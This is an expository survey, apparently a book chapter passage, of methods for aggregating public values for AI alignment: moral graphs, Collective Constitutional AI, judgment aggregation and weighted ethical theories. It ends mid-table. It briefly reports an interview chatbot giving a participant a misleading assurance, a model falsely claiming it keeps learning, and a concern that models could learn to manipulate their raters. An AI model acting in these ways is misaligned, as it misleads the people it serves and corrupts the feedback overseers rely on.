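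Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how a city spends part of its money and a single decision is unavoidable. Only about 6.5 percent of Parisians voted in 2023, and wealthier people tend to be overrepresented in such votes. Abia Alonso and colleagues want to balance the votes with a value system for the whole population, and suggest an intermediate p to give poorer residents more influence. Raising poorer residents' weights wᵢ seems more direct, because a higher p boosts anyone with unusual views, including rich people.

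They also suggest dealing with some disagreements before aggregation. Some Americans associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, and averaging their ratings could produce a meaning of "security" that neither side accepts. Designers could split security into "public security" and "personal security", so that the two sides disagree about priority instead of meaning, or have people deliberate until they share a definition.

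## Values described in interviews: the moral graph

Before "security" can be split into two values, someone has to find out what people mean by the word. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start from that problem in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot interviews each participant about how a language model should answer a difficult question, and records the participant's value as a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants then judge which values are wiser. The values and judgments form a moral graph, which the researchers want developers to use in training language models.

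### Values as criteria of attention

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy is a value, because the person cherishes intimacy, while opening hours are a practical matter.

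To make this definition usable, Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they attend to when they make a meaningful choice. A values card lists those things under a title and a short summary. In the paper's example, "honesty" becomes three different cards.

| Card | What the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | How strong the evidence is, and where fact ends and speculation begins |
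| Honest Exchange | How others could misread the words, and openings for them to give their own view |
| Embodied Authenticity | Whether the words feel true, and chances to speak from the heart when it is risky |

Suppose a friend asks for feedback on her business plan. Someone guided by Epistemic Humility might stress how little they know about the market, while someone guided by Embodied Authenticity might say at once that the plan feels wrong.

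### From a slogan to a card

In the interviews, participants answered questions from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Those who offered a slogan or a rule could get follow-up questions about what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it.

In one of the trial's questions, an imagined user describes herself as a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. One participant answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, the participant cited the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said that, looking back, she pays attention to how others would feel, how scared she was and the full outcome of her actions, and that she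 turns to the Bible for guidance.

The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where the beliefs guide decisions.

The card leaves out the participant's verdict on abortion, as the researchers intended, but it also leaves out her concern for how others would feel and adds loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. This was misleading, because the researchers want to use the graph to train a single model for everyone. She then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the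 chatbot ended the interview without adding her condition. In Jiminy's format, she could have written that condition as the "if" part of a norm.

The researchers' test rated this answer the most ideological, so other interviews probably went better. This example still supports the complaint in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) that reducing whole conversations to a few values is "very lossy compression". Newer language models may summarise more faithfully than GPT-4, but a short card will always omit most of a conversation.

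### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues describe three ways in which two values can fit together. The two may suit different contexts. One may correct an error or omission in the other, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. Or a third value may show how to balance them, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a more comprehensive value. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of honesty and tact, where respect for the person one is talking to can explain when each should take priority.

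Value A counts as wiser than value B in a context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with other concerns.

Few people could apply that definition without help, so GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, a parent who used to care about inspiring discipline realises that the aim was always a sense of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity is a more powerful way to get there. Participants are asked whether the parent became wiser, and answer yes, no or not sure. If enough of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", labelled with the context. The cards and arrows form a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links.

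Some pairs of values have no arrow between them. For example, participants did not consider igniting curiosity wiser than fostering a healthy family environment, or the reverse. Each serves a different good, so moving between them would be a change of focus.

### Why not vote, average or bargain?

Klingefjord and colleagues reject both voting on values and averaging them, for two reasons. First, people often hold different values because they live in different circumstances, and an average loses the information about which value works where. Second, people learn, so voting or averaging may favor values that more experienced people have outgrown.

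The researchers object to markets and bargaining because of scale. A market usually matches two parties at a time, and bargainers must tell each other which trade-offs they would accept, which becomes impractical with millions of people. The researchers prefer something closer to Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared object and eventually approves it.

These are good reasons to collect more than votes on isolated values, but the moral graph still requires aggregation. Participants vote on each arrow, and someone must choose a rule for picking the leading values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a 2023 design document from the same group, calls this rule an aggregation function. It also describes a possible trade-off between legitimacy and wisdom. Counting only direct votes is easiest to defend in public, while following chains of arrows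 may find wiser values that few people chose directly.

If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, Alice's vote can count for Carla's value too. The case for following such chains rests on the assumption that Alice trusts Betty's judgment on this subject. But Alice has only endorsed Betty's value, and she might disagree with Betty about Carla's card if she read it. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold for one step and needs more research beyond that.

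### How PageRank picks the leaders

The paper selects the leading values in each context with PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A card's score is the share of time that an imaginary reader would spend on it. The reader starts at a random card and keeps moving to a card that participants judged wiser, picking at random if there are several. In the standard version, the reader also jumps to a random card 15 percent of the time, and whenever no card was judged wiser than the current one.

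The following invented example has six values. Participants judge S wiser than P, Q and R. The table shows how further judgments change the scores.

| Further judgments | P, Q and R (each) | S | T | U | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.5% | 11.7% | 11.7% | S |
| T is wiser than S | 8.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% | 8.6% | T |
| T and U are both wiser than S | 8.6% | 30.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | S |

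In the middle row, T leads with one arrow, although S has three. PageRank can therefore rank a rare insight first, but a single arrow can also decide the result. The bottom row is harder to defend, because S leads although participants judged both T and U wiser. This happens because T and U each receive only half of what S passes on. If those judgments were unanimous, the result would violate the Pareto condition. A designer could avoid this by considering only values with nothing above them, but a value that nobody had compared with anything would then also qualify.

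If P appeared as two cards with slightly different wording, both would pass their scores to S, so Klingefjord and colleagues merge cards when a language model judges that people following them would attend to exactly the same things. In the trial, 95 percent of participants felt that their merged card represented them well.

### What a cycle would mean

A cycle occurs if participants judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The Meaning Alignment Institute treats this as a warning that groups are fighting for their own interests instead of saying what is wise. It proposes removing the arrows involved and settling the question another way. The 2024 paper suggests voting or using separate models for different people.

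However, a cycle can arise without self-interest. Each arrow represents a kind of majority judgment, and these judgments can form a cycle even when everyone answers sincerely, as in Condorcet's example of three voters.

The reverse error seems more worrying. If 60 percent of participants always place their own group's values above those of the other 40 percent, the arrows all point the same way and no cycle appears. The threshold for drawing an arrow determines whether the method detects this split. The 2024 paper describes a simple majority. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the trial, describes a stricter rule that drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too scattered. The stricter rule protects minorities better, but it leaves the graph without arrows where people disagree most.

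### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI funded a trial with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the question about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, or one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows.

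| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Completed a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value ended up in a fair position | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about others' values | 70.3% |

The paper's summary says that 89 percent of participants thought the graph was fair, but participants answered after seeing only three cards: their own, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Elsewhere the paper says that the same 89 percent endorsed the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because a person can consider the graph fair and still think it ranked the wrong value higher.

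The high figures suggest that people liked the process, including those who began with slogans, but don't show that people would like the results. The 2023 report notes that participants had never used a model trained on the graph, and predicts that satisfaction will fall once such a model does things that some of them oppose. Lazar and Manuali also think such projects rely too much on participants approving summaries after the fact.

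The 2023 report also describes promising agreement across party lines, including cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged a third one wiser. Part of this agreement comes from the question, which was what a chatbot should take into account when it answers the girl. Participants could agree on that while still disagreeing about abortion, so the graph helps guide how the chatbot responds without settling the underlying moral dispute.

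Contested arrows were rare. The 2023 report counted 71 possible arrows with enough votes and dropped two because people disagreed about their direction. The 2024 paper found one small cycle, whose arrows the researchers ignored. But GPT-4 had first grouped cards that might plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. Participants judged only pairs from those groups, so they may never have compared values in deep conflict.

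Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards carry over to new situations. Participants approved cards written for their own question 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for another question 38.3 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that the cards generalise. It could equally mean that many cards are vague enough to fit any question, a worry Lazar and Manuali raise about consensus statements written by language models.

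### Do people with experience rise to the top?

The researchers hoped the graph would identify expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. To test this, they searched the abortion interviews for people who said they had had or considered an abortion. They found 60, with 20 different values among them. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of these interviews. As the researchers added arrows from more participants, it rose to first place under PageRank, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

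This shows that the mechanism can work, but the evidence is one value on one question, so the paper's summary overstates the result by saying that expert values "often" rise. Most of the experienced group expressed some other value. The woman whose card became "Religious Adherence" seems to fit the same definition of experience, but participants preferred "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Many believers would call that a different view of religious authority, not a wiser version of hers.

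### The influence of the stories

Every arrow depends on a story that GPT-4 wrote to make one particular change look like growth. The model could probably also write a touching story about the opposite change, in which a parent learns that curiosity fades without discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases can affect the stories and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts of changed values instead. A simple check would be to show half the participants a story about the opposite change.

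Each arrow also rests on few votes. If 500 people judge three stories each, 100 arrows get an average of at most 15 judgments per arrow. This matters because one arrow can change which value ranks first, as the invented example showed.

The interviews may also influence people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. According to the 2023 report, 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. They may have discovered what they already valued or adopted what the chatbot suggested, and a satisfaction survey cannot show which. In its design document, the institute calls this risk "leading the witness" and warns that whoever runs the system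 could use it to plant values that serve their own interests.

In a forum discussion of the paper, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, one reader asks whether the researchers tried varying the process to see what changes. The reader also doubts the paper's claim that training on values cards is less likely to go wrong than training on preferences, because a model trained hard enough to score well on any card could learn to manipulate the people who rate it. On this view, the format mainly determines how much of the moral judgment people can read and how much they leave to the model's common sense.

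### Conflicts of interest and power

According to the design document, the method suits questions with an answer that balances everyone's concerns, but not questions about who should win and who should lose. The interviews also filter out competitive aims. If a participant wants to "make the suckers pay", the chatbot looks for a more sympathetic motive, such as taking control of one's situation.

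This makes agreement easier but hides information. A tenant and a landlord might both end up with cards about security and fairness while still disagreeing about who should pay. A simple vote would have recorded that conflict. The Meaning Alignment Institute has nevertheless proposed a moral graph for San Francisco's housing policy debate and has discussed peacebuilding with other groups. Both seem to involve the kind of conflict that the institute warns about in its own document. A graph might still help the parties prepare to bargain by showing which disagreements are only about slogans.

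Even for ordinary questions, the best value for a person may not be the best one for an AI system. Participants described what they themselves would attend to, but an AI system's role might differ from a human's, and Klingefjord and colleagues mention therapy as an example. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies showing that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike. Asking participants directly about the AI system's role might reduce this problem, but they would have less personal experience to draw on.

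### From values cards to thick models of value

The 2024 paper left training to future work. It proposed identifying the context at each point in a conversation, looking up the leading value for that context, and rewarding answers that follow that value's card. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord then raised $5,550 to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open model. The Meaning Alignment Institute trained *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model, on artificial conversations using an explicit representation of values. The institute's project list describes the graph for such a model as synthetic too, which presumably means that a language model supplied the values. If so, the model can show whether training on cards works, but neither the 500 participants nor anyone else had a say in its values.

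Edelman and colleagues place the moral graph in a broader programme they call thick models of value. They argue that preferences mix values with addiction, fashion and social pressure. Plain text has a different weakness, because the same words can justify conflicting actions. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. A thick model restricts what can count as a value, for instance by requiring that it be part of living well or that it improve on an earlier value. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related gap by collecting people's written reasons along with their choices.

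Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. The comparison is only partly convincing. They would exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because they consider it merely a means, but some people regard it as part of a good life. A rule that one value must improve on another also needs a standard of improvement, which people with different religious or political views may not share.

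The Meaning Alignment Institute admits that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, it nonetheless imagines AI representatives that negotiate for citizens in real time, based on a structured understanding of their values. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because people who lose need to be able to inspect the procedure before they will accept the result. A representative built from values cards would be harder for a citizen to check than a vote count, because she would have to examine the interview, the merging of cards, the stories and the ranking rule.

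## Written principles chosen by the public: Collective Constitutional AI

The public can also vote on written principles directly. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the votes into a list of principles and trained a model on it.

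The training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. A language model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These picks replace the annotators' picks used in ordinary reward training.

### From statements to a constitution

The 1,002 participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor submissions. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30.

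Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. The stakeholders in Jiminy's smart home disagree about whether illegal activity should be reported.

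Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper doesn't explain why.) A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723.

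| First group agrees | Second group agrees | Everyone together | Score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 | No |
| 100% | 73% | 90% | 0.73 | Yes |

The first two statements have equal support overall, but the second fails because its opponents are concentrated in one group. This scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If blind users are spread across both groups, for example, they could lose every vote, and their opposition would barely lower any statement's score.

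The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles, which Anthropic published in full in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

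Selecting for consensus removed most of the disagreement. For example, one statement put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither was selected. The researchers labelled eight of their starting statements as potentially controversial, and only one, about conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 principles. Like GenEth, the method leaves out contested questions that the resulting system will still have to answer.

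### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's 75 principles and the other used Anthropic's 58, some of which come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The two lists share about half their ideas, but the public's focuses more on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
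|---|---|---|
| Test of knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. A 22-point gap means people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper's summary calls the two models equivalent on harmlessness, although this gap was just large enough to be statistically significant.

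The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a social stereotype test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of real Americans, whether conservative or liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may have wanted this, since someone can hold strong political opinions and still prefer a chatbot that avoids politics.

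None of these tests directly measures whether the model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles.

### The discursive dilemma

A vote to agree or disagree is a yes-or-no judgment, and judgments can be logically connected. Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory that studies how to combine such judgments. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Three people accept that the chatbot should answer if and only if its information is reliable and the answer is unlikely to lead to harm.

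| | Reliable? | Unlikely to lead to harm? | Should it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two premises. This inconsistency, called the discursive dilemma, arises because a different majority supports each premise, and only Ana belongs to both.

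*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will vote yes only if they believe that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three vote no, even though two of the three accept any given premise.

List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements P and Q, the combined statement "P and Q", and its negation. They call a set of judgments rational if it meets three requirements. It must be complete, accepting each statement or its negation. It must be consistent, never accepting both. It must also be deductively closed, which means accepting every statement under consideration that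 follows from those already accepted. No rule that always produces a rational collective set can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their judgments with each other.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

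Systematicity resembles Arrow's independence condition but also requires equal treatment of all statements. It is the easiest of the three to give up, because some statements are reasons for others, and a group may sensibly treat reasons and conclusions differently.

Requiring more than a simple majority doesn't avoid the theorem, but it leads to a different failure. If the three people must be unanimous, they avoid contradiction but have no collective view on either premise. Collective Constitutional AI gives up completeness in the same way, since its constitution takes no position on whether liberty or the common good should come first.

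The high cut-off makes outright contradictions unlikely. Given the sizes of the two groups, a score of 0.723 requires at least 82 percent agreement overall. If fewer than a fifth of people reject each of five principles, at least one person accepts all five, so the five can contradict each other only if that person holds contradictory views. This reasoning is approximate here because most participants voted on only a fraction of the statements.

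### Three escapes and their costs

In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) compare procedures that give up systematicity. The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the conclusion. The conclusion-based procedure takes a vote on the conclusion alone. The distance-based procedure chooses the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest disagreements with individuals, added up over all people and statements. The painkiller example has four consistent sets.

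| Reliable, unlikely to harm, answer | Disagreements with Ana | With Ben | With Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The chatbot should answer under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based one. The distance-based procedure gives a three-way tie, so the group needs a tie-breaking rule.

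The first two procedures are fast because they do little more than count votes. The distance-based procedure is in the same complexity class as the Kemeny rule, so it is about as hard to compute. With only twenty independent premises, there are already more than a million consistent sets to search. Endriss and colleagues show how to express this search so that standard optimisation software can handle it.

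Each solution creates another problem. The conclusion-based procedure leaves the group without agreed reasons, so it gives no guidance on the next case. The premise-based procedure can override a unanimous conclusion, as it would for the three employees. It also gives people a reason to lie. Ben, who doesn't want the chatbot to answer, could change the collective answer to no by falsely saying that the information is unreliable. Endriss and colleagues prove that finding such a lie is NP-complete in general, but this difficulty offers little protection in a group of three.

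List and Pettit also consider restricting the range of opinion. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Majority voting then gives the same judgments as the person in the middle, so it is consistent. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern. Participants in the 2023 experiment only voted and wrote statements, but Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants deliberate in future.

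### Approved principles that conflict on a case

Using a constitution resembles the premise-based procedure. The public votes on the principles, and the model works out what they imply for each conversation. Conflicts can arise even if every voter is consistent, as in this invented vote:

| | Always give information that users request | Never give information that could help someone harm themselves | Overdose information could help someone harm themselves |
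|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a user asks about overdoses, the majority's judgments require the chatbot both to answer and to refuse. The contradiction arises only when all three statements are combined. Endriss and colleagues explain that majority voting is guaranteed to be consistent only when every contradictory set of statements includes one or two that are contradictory on their own. Checking whether a long list has this property is extremely hard.

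Most principles in the public's constitution are softer than these, such as choosing the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" or "least scary". Nearly everyone can accept both because each person imagines a sensible balance between them. Ana may think the chatbot should write a horror story for an adult who asks for one, while Ben thinks it should decline. They can agree with both principles and still disagree about the story, and we can't tell from their votes which principle should take priority.

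When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model with the public's constitution refused and the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. They also asked both models whether they could learn new things. The model with Anthropic's constitution correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences, but the model with the public's constitution said that it was constantly learning and became smarter with more data. Huang and colleagues connect this answer to a principle in the public's constitution that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". That constitution also asks for responses that are "as truthful as possible", so one principle seems to have overridden another, although nobody had voted for that priority. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so such conflicts may be less common in ordinary conversations.

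### Combining the principles

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Training still weights ideas implicitly. Constitutional AI normally applies one randomly drawn principle to each comparison, so an idea that appears in several principles has more influence. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates for this reason, but nine of the 75 principles still mention honesty, truth, facts or misinformation, and only one mentions disability. They considered drawing principles in proportion to their consensus scores, which would at least have tied the weights to the votes.

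*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much the method of combining principles matters. The researchers used pairs of chatbot answers with a preferred answer already on record. The pairs came from three datasets: PRISM, which includes conversations on social and ethical subjects; AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions; and Chatbot Arena, which collects ordinary users' choices. Language models proposed principles that might explain the preferences and recorded which answer each principle favoured, if it applied. The researchers then used lists of 30 principles to predict the preferred answer in new pairs.

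They compared several ways of combining the same principles. A language-model judge read the whole list and chose an answer. A majority vote chose the answer that more principles favoured. A priority rule followed the applicable principle that had been most accurate in the past, and a decision tree checked a few principles in sequence. The figures are averages over the three datasets and six combinations of models, and guessing would score 50 percent.

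| Method | Accuracy with the original principles | Accuracy with refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge chose the same answer as the majority vote in only 73 percent of pairs. Clifford and colleagues discarded principles that rarely applied or predicted badly and rewrote others using examples where those had failed. Agreement then rose to 78 percent, although both figures have a margin of error of about 4 points.

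The judge was probably more accurate at first because it could supply criteria missing from the list. That helps prediction, but it also means the list doesn't fully explain the judge's choices. After refinement, the majority vote was almost as accurate, so a developer might lose little accuracy by using a rule that anyone can inspect.

A majority vote still depends on what each principle means, and language models' interpretations vary too. When two models both considered a refined principle relevant, their judgments of which answer it favoured matched 73 percent of the time. When one model judged the same principles twice, its judgments matched about 80 percent of the time. A public that approves a constitution for one model may therefore get different behaviour when the developer replaces the model.

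These principles came from preference data, not a public vote, so the percentages may not apply to the 2023 constitution. But many of that constitution's principles are at least as vague, and it does not rank them.

### Proposed remedies

Bachmann and colleagues point out that the 2023 process offers no formal guarantees about whose views the constitution will represent. They propose treating the choice of a constitution as a committee election, with principles as the candidates. Suppose a constitution has room for five principles, and 60 of 100 voters approve five about free speech while the other 40 approve five about protecting people from offence. Choosing the most popular principles gives all five places to the first group, while a proportional rule gives three to the first group and two to the second. Group-aware consensus gives all ten principles a score of zero if Polis separates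 the two groups.

A proportional constitution would include the disputes that the 2023 process left out, which seems fairer to minorities, but it would also contain more conflicting principles. Members of a real committee can negotiate when they disagree. A list of principles needs a rule for combining them instead, and this need is more urgent when the principles are elected proportionally.

Decided cases could supply some of what the list lacks. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges, who start from general rules and use precedents to work out what the rules mean. A constitution could be accompanied, for example, by a decision that an adult who asks for a frightening story should get one, and the reason for that decision. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest asking participants to judge a model's behaviour in particular situations. A new situation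 may still fit several precedents that support different decisions, and Caputo notes that judges then turn to considerations such as justice and policy.

Votes on cases can also clash with votes on principles, as when one majority approves a set of principles and another rejects what they imply for a case. The group then faces the discursive dilemma again and must decide which vote takes priority, but it would discover the clash before the model is in use.

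Bell and colleagues learn principles from the reasons people give for their choices. In one example, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite replies. Someone who saw only the choice might infer a principle favouring detail, but the annotator chose the longer reply because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase in English, seemed dismissive.

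Their method uses a language model to rewrite each reason as a general principle, groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. It also adds principles from people's general statements about how AI should behave, because everyday comparisons rarely involve serious dangers. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone. The method improves the principles but still produces a list, and it relies on a language model for interpretation at two steps.

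### In defence of vague principles

Vague wording can be an advantage. People who disagree about horror stories, medical advice and politics can all support a principle like "be respectful", because each can interpret it in their own way. Many national constitutions rely on the same kind of agreement and leave courts to settle the details. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can often settle a practical question without agreeing on a deeper theory. General principles may also work better in situations nobody foresaw. *C3AI* cites a study by Sandipan Kundu and others in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce relatively harmless assistants, though specific principles gave finer control.

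This is a good argument for starting with vague principles, but it weakens the claim that the public has decided how the model behaves. A language model fills in the details, and the voters never see its interpretation, whereas a court publishes its reasons and people can appeal. The 2023 constitution includes principles that favour the response that has "the most good qualities" or is "most worthwhile". These leave nearly the whole decision to the model, and almost anyone could agree to them, so high agreement on such statements is weak evidence of shared values.

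The public's influence is clearest where its principles were specific, as with scary stories and asking for clarification. But specific wording is risky, since many people who voted for a less scary chatbot probably didn't mean to forbid horror fiction. Huang and colleagues say they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour alongside the abstract statements. Voters could then have kept the general wording but objected to a particular reading of it.

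## Ethical theories with weights: a rescue robot choosing between a patient and insulin

A written principle such as "be as helpful as possible" leaves most of the moral judgments to whoever interprets it. An ethical theory is more complete. Utilitarianism, for example, implies a ranking of the options in any case whose facts are known, so a designer could ask people which theory they accept and derive the rankings from their answers. But people accept different theories, and many are unsure which to accept, so the designer needs a weight for each theory and a rule for combining them. Most of the available rules come from research on moral uncertainty, the problem of what one person should do when they don't know which theory is right.

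### Two rooms on fire

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot called FROBO in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The room on the left contains insulin that is almost impossible to replace, and many diabetics may die without it if the blockade continues. An unconscious patient lies in the room on the right. FROBO can deal with only one fire.

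Szabo and Modgil encode an ethical theory as a function that gives each option a number, called its choiceworthiness. Each theory also has a credence, a weight between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. In their example, the goal under the utilitarian theory is to save as many lives as possible, based on FROBO's prediction that the blockade will last. The deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, has a single rule: fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger.

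| Theory | Credence | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |

They leave open how anyone would arrive at these numbers.

### What a credence measures

The 0.6 could be one person's confidence that utilitarianism is right or the share of people who support it. Szabo and Modgil mostly mean the share of supporters but allow both readings. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, likewise suggest taking credences either from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders.

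The two readings describe different situations. Suppose that in one hospital all 100 staff members are 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in deontology. In another, 60 are certain of utilitarianism and 40 are certain of deontology. The average credences are the same, but in the first hospital everyone has the same reason to hedge, while in the second a rule that always follows utilitarianism overrides the same 40 people every time.

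In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare one person's moral uncertainty to uncertainty about facts. In their example, a doctor doesn't know which of two equally likely conditions a patient has. Each of two drugs cures one condition completely but kills a patient who has the other. A third drug almost completely cures either condition. The doctor should give the third drug, even though she knows that one of the others would work better. They conclude that a morally uncertain person should likewise consider both how likely each moral theory is to be right and how much is at stake under it.

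This argument doesn't carry over easily to shares of supporters, because a theory supported by 1 percent of the staff doesn't necessarily have a 1 percent chance of being right. A group could still use the same rule, but it would need a different justification, such as fairness to each supporter, and fairness may well favour a different rule.

### Four rules and three options

Several of the rules can't give different answers when there are only two options, so this example adds an invented third. FROBO drags the patient into the corridor, where they may still die, and then saves most of the insulin. Suppose this partial rescue scores 0.8 under utilitarianism and 1.5 under deontology.

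- Following the favourite theory means choosing the best option according to the theory with the highest credence.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness means multiplying each theory's score for an option by the theory's credence, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total.
- Borda voting uses only the theories' rankings. This version subtracts the number of options ranked above an option from the usual count of those below it, and the credences weight the scores.
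- Variance normalisation first puts the theories on a common scale. It subtracts each theory's average score, divides by the standard deviation of its scores (a measure of how spread out they are), and then weights the results by credence.

| Rule | Insulin | Partial rescue | Patient | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | – | – | – | Insulin |
| Borda voting | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Insulin |
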